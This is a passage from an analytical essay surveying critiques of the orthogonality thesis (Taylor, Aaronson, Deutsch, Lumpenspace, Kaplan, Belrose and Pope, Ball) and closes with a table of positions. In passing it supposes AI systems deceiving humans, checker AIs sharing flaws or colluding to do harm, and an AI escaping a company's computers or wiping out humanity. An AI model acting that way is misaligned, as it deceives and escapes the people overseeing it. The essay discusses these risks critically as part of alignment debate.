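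He regards permanent victory by one machine as the hardest case for his view. He says such a machine could never stop thinking, because it would have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully model. That is probably true, but it gives his view little support, because a machine could think hard about its security forever and still use the remaining space for paperclips.

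A commenter on the essay also questioned whether competition favours intelligence, arguing that ants thrive with little of it and that programs that copied themselves with few resources and changed quickly might overwhelm a few highly intelligent ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another reader objected that even the strong form of the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and that competition obviously favours some goals over others. If so, Lumpenspace is arguing against people who use "orthogonality" to mean a view about the likely future.

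He lists results that would count against his view, including two that researchers could test. One is that increasingly capable models keep exactly the targets they were trained on even as their understanding of the world changes. The other is that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that seek intelligence in complex environments.

Lumpenspace put his case more bluntly in a spring 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, who published it with a transcript as *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. Shapira asked whether intelligence tends towards morality, and Lumpenspace said no. He didn't know what kind of morality a superintelligence would have, only that "it will not have boring goals", and he considers paperclips boring. He puts the chance that AI leaves no biological humans at about 30%, but the chance that it leaves nothing of value at close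 to zero. He expects our successors to "supersede" us and doesn't mind.

Boredom is a weak reason to expect this. Boredom helps an animal stop doing things that no longer get it what it wants, so what bores an agent depends on what it values. A mind that wanted paperclips would have no reason to tire of them. Lumpenspace also told Shapira that nobody can predict how a superintelligence thinks, and compared people who try to a mouse that sees a human as a rival for cheese. If that is right, nobody can predict that a superintelligence will never be dull, either.

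Elsewhere he has asked readers to compare a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, and to notice that curiosity increases with intelligence. But all of these except the thermostat evolved on the same planet, and curiosity is useful for nearly any goal, so an intelligent paperclip maximiser would look curious too.

The physicist David Deutsch calls human beings "universal explainers". He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a mind past a certain threshold can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Minds beyond the threshold may differ in speed and memory, but there is no higher kind of understanding. On this view, a general AI would be a person. It could criticise any of its ideas, including its ideas about what to want, so nobody could build one that was permanently unable to question a goal such as making paperclips.

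Deutsch's idea is a more serious challenge to fixed goals than boredom is. But Häggström's answer to Müller and Cannon also applies here, because a machine could be able to question its goal and still have no motive to abandon it. Human beings are Deutsch's own example of universal explainers, and some have devoted their lives to conquest. His view is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict how a superintelligence thinks, because if a superintelligence is a person with more speed and memory, we already know quite a lot about it.

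### Aaronson on education

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, rejected what he called the practical version of the thesis. He wrote that if knowledge and values are really independent of each other, it is hard to see how education and enlightenment could make people morally better. He also found it strange that the paperclip maximiser in the usual story masters human moral philosophy more thoroughly than any philosopher, so that it can deceive us, but never uses what it has learned to question its own goal. He acknowledged that this is possible but denied that it is "trivial".

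Aaronson considers the obvious counterexample of educated Nazis. He thinks that most of the professors among them were second-rate and resented better colleagues who despised Hitler, and he treats the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who led the campaign against "Jewish physics", had both won Nobel Prizes. Still, Aaronson's argument requires only a tendency, which a few exceptions don't disprove.

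Someone who accepts the practical claim can still believe in education. Schools teach children who already care about other people, so learning about distant famines can make them more generous. The practical claim is that greater ability does not supply that concern for others. Heylighen's argument raises the question of whether a language model gets something like it from human writing, and Aaronson's intuition deserves some weight here.

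### Jessica Taylor's middle position

Jessica Taylor rejects both Land's view and Yudkowsky's. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she formulates Land's view, which she calls diagonality, as the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. She thinks this is false because the standard theories of ideal reasoning leave an agent's utility function open. She also rejects Yudkowsky's equal-difficulty claim. She thinks minds change their values as they become more intelligent, but don't all end up with the same ones.

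Taylor interprets the equal-difficulty claim in terms of program length. If an intelligent mind takes a million bits to write down and a goal takes 500, an agent with that goal should take about 1,000,500. She objects that some goals can reuse ideas the mind needs anyway. Suppose one such goal adds only 50 bits. An engineer could ignore the 450-bit difference. But if each extra bit halves a program's probability, as it does in Hutter's AIXI, the goal that adds 50 bits is 2^450 times as likely to turn up by chance as one that adds 500. A defender of the claim could reply that a goal's difficulty should be measured relative to what the mind already knows. A mind able to run a factory has the idea of a paperclip, so the goal of making paperclips would also add few bits.

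Taylor also argues that we can't always tell where an agent's beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose the workshop planner thinks a delivery of wire has a 50% chance of arriving. It values running the press at 12 if the wire arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and running the kitchen at 3 if the wire arrives and 6 if it doesn't. The press has an expected value of 6 and the kitchen 4.5, so the planner chooses the press. A second planner gives the wire a 75% chance. It values the press at 8 if the wire arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and the kitchen at 2 if the wire arrives and 12 if it doesn't. Its expected values are the same as the first planner's, so it makes the same choice. Taylor reasons that beliefs obviously change with intelligence, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, values probably change with it too.

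She considers this argument weaker than her one from the limits of real reasoners, and it has a gap, because describing the same conduct in two ways doesn't show that the conduct will change when the planner improves. But she applies it well to Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay us for every paperclip. He used the example because he found it easier to ask readers to imagine a strange belief, that paperclips bring wealth, than a strange desire. She points out that more intelligent people would form different beliefs about which aliens keep their promises and what counts as a paperclip, and so would act differently.

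Taylor's most convincing argument is about what happens to a goal when its owner's picture of the world changes. Evolution gave us desires for food and company long before anyone knew physics, and it isn't clear how to restate those desires in terms of quantum fields. Researchers have looked for a general way to translate old goals into new pictures of the world, but Taylor finds the results unsatisfying. She suspects that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and would seem increasingly unnatural to much more intelligent ones. She says a satisfactory method of translation would change her mind.

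Taylor supports this with examples from philosophy. People who have thought hard about personal identity are more likely to accept that a perfect copy of someone would be that person, and she takes this as a sign that thinking makes values simpler and more symmetrical. Another explanation may be that people who find such conclusions attractive are more likely to keep thinking about them.

Taylor offers logical induction, an idealised method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, as a model of a mind that changes without converging. Many small programs bet on which statements are true, and the odds become more consistent as proofs come in. The method could settle on any of a range of probabilities for statements that can never be proved or disproved, but it still revises those probabilities along the way to fit everything else. Taylor thinks values may behave the same way.

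Asked how far intelligence and values are from being independent, Taylor guesses that they are only three degrees from Land's diagonal, though she admits she doesn't know what question this answers. The researcher Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences end up with different values, only some of which we could accept. He thought this put her much closer in practice to Yudkowsky than to Land. He seems right, since Taylor says her thesis does not imply that superintelligences will be good.

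*Orthogonality Is Expensive* reports a related argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that a mind able to serve any goal would be inefficiently general. A planner whose only goal is paperclips can learn to run the press by habit, whereas one that must be ready for any goal has to consult its model every day. Real minds should therefore fall between the two, with some goals built into their habits. This would make it harder to change a finished mind's goal. The argument doesn't favour good goals over bad ones, because a habit of making meals is as efficient as a habit of making paperclips.

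### Safety plans that count on intelligence

Some people in the AI industry have proposed making AI safe by relying on a link between intelligence and good conduct. In 2023 Elon Musk said he would build an AI that sought the truth above all and tried to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe.

Musk's plan relies more on Bostrom's premise than it seems to, because developers must supply the goal, in this case curiosity, as they must in Hinton's proposal for maternal instincts. Musk also claims that a curious machine would protect us, which doesn't follow. A biologist fascinated by frogs may dissect them, and a machine could satisfy its interest in people by studying a few specimens or a good recording.

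Craig Kaplan, who studied under the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and now owns the website superintelligence.com, told Shapira in November 2026 that "the smarter an intelligent entity becomes, the more thoughtful it is." Shapira raised the case of a machine built for slaughter and much more intelligent than us. Kaplan thought it would realise that killing everybody is not a good purpose. He compared it to people who see a nice flower and don't destroy all flowers just because they can.

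But people do destroy flowers to build car parks, which is closer to what Bostrom feared. Kaplan also relies on more than thoughtfulness. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with present methods. He thinks that giving millions of people a personal superintelligence would reduce it to 1% or less, and that networks of AIs checking each other's work would then bring it down to 0.01%.

Kaplan's 0.01% figure depends on the AIs making independent mistakes. If each of four AIs has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous plan, all four will then miss it only once in 10,000 times. But if there is also a 1% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss it, the total rises to about 1%, and adding more AIs hardly helps. Models trained on much the same text may well share flaws, and they might also help each other do harm.

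### Accepting the thesis and rejecting the alarm

Other critics accept Bostrom's claim but think it proves very little. In 2024, the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the argument that a trained AI will probably have a harmful goal because far more possible goals are harmful to us than harmless. They replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful, because far more rules fit a set of training photographs and fail on new ones than succeed on both. Trained networks usually do well on new photographs, so, they argue, we can learn little about the minds developers will produce by counting the possible ones.

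In *counting arguments and ai*, the blogger segyges makes a similar argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Segyges writes that the orthogonality thesis in its basic form is "basically inoffensive and seems roughly correct", but objects to what people build on it.

This objection is sound against anyone who infers doom from the possibility claim alone, but it isn't evidence that training favours good goals. The practical claim that capability doesn't guarantee good values still stands, because it doesn't depend on a counting argument.

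Dean Ball, who was a senior adviser on AI in the Trump White House, disagrees with people who fear catastrophe mainly about what intelligence can achieve, not about whether it fixes values. *2023 Or, Why I am Not a Doomer*, published in March 2026, attacks the assumption that a superintelligence could "do anything". The main dispute is over whether a single system could transform the world so quickly that nobody had any influence over the result. Someone could agree with Ball on this and still expect superintelligences to have dreadful goals.

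Ball's critics understood him this way. *What If Superintelligence Is Just Weak?* replies that an AI would only need to be better than we are, not all-powerful, to wipe us out. A commenter on the post thought Ball might be right that biological weapons are too difficult even for a superintelligence, but disagreed with him about persuading people and escaping from a company's computers.

### Which claim each of them denies

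| | Possibility claim | Equal-difficulty claim | Practical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | Doubts it for machines with one fixed goal | Denies it | Denies much of it for language models |
| Land | Denies it | Denies it | Accepts it, if "good" means good by human standards |
| Lumpenspace | Accepts it | Denies it | Accepts it, with the same condition |
| Taylor | Has doubts | Denies it | Accepts it |
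| Aaronson | Accepts it | No clear position | Doubts it |
| Musk | No clear position | No clear position | Accepts it in effect, since developers must supply the curiosity |
| Kaplan | No clear position | No clear position | Denies part of it |
| Belrose and Pope | Accept it | No clear position | Think the possibility claim can't support it |

Some of these entries are inferences, because few of these people distinguish the three claims in the way that Lumpenspace and Taylor roughly do. Land and Heylighen come closest to denying Bostrom's 2012 claim, which was about "possible artificial intellects".

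*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* says that people who reject orthogonality expect AI to be benevolent by default. That fits many moral realists and perhaps Kaplan, but not Land, Lumpenspace or Taylor. A survey that asked only whether people accept the orthogonality thesis would put Lumpenspace, who thinks there is a fair chance that a superintelligence will replace us, in the same group as people who expect it to look after us.
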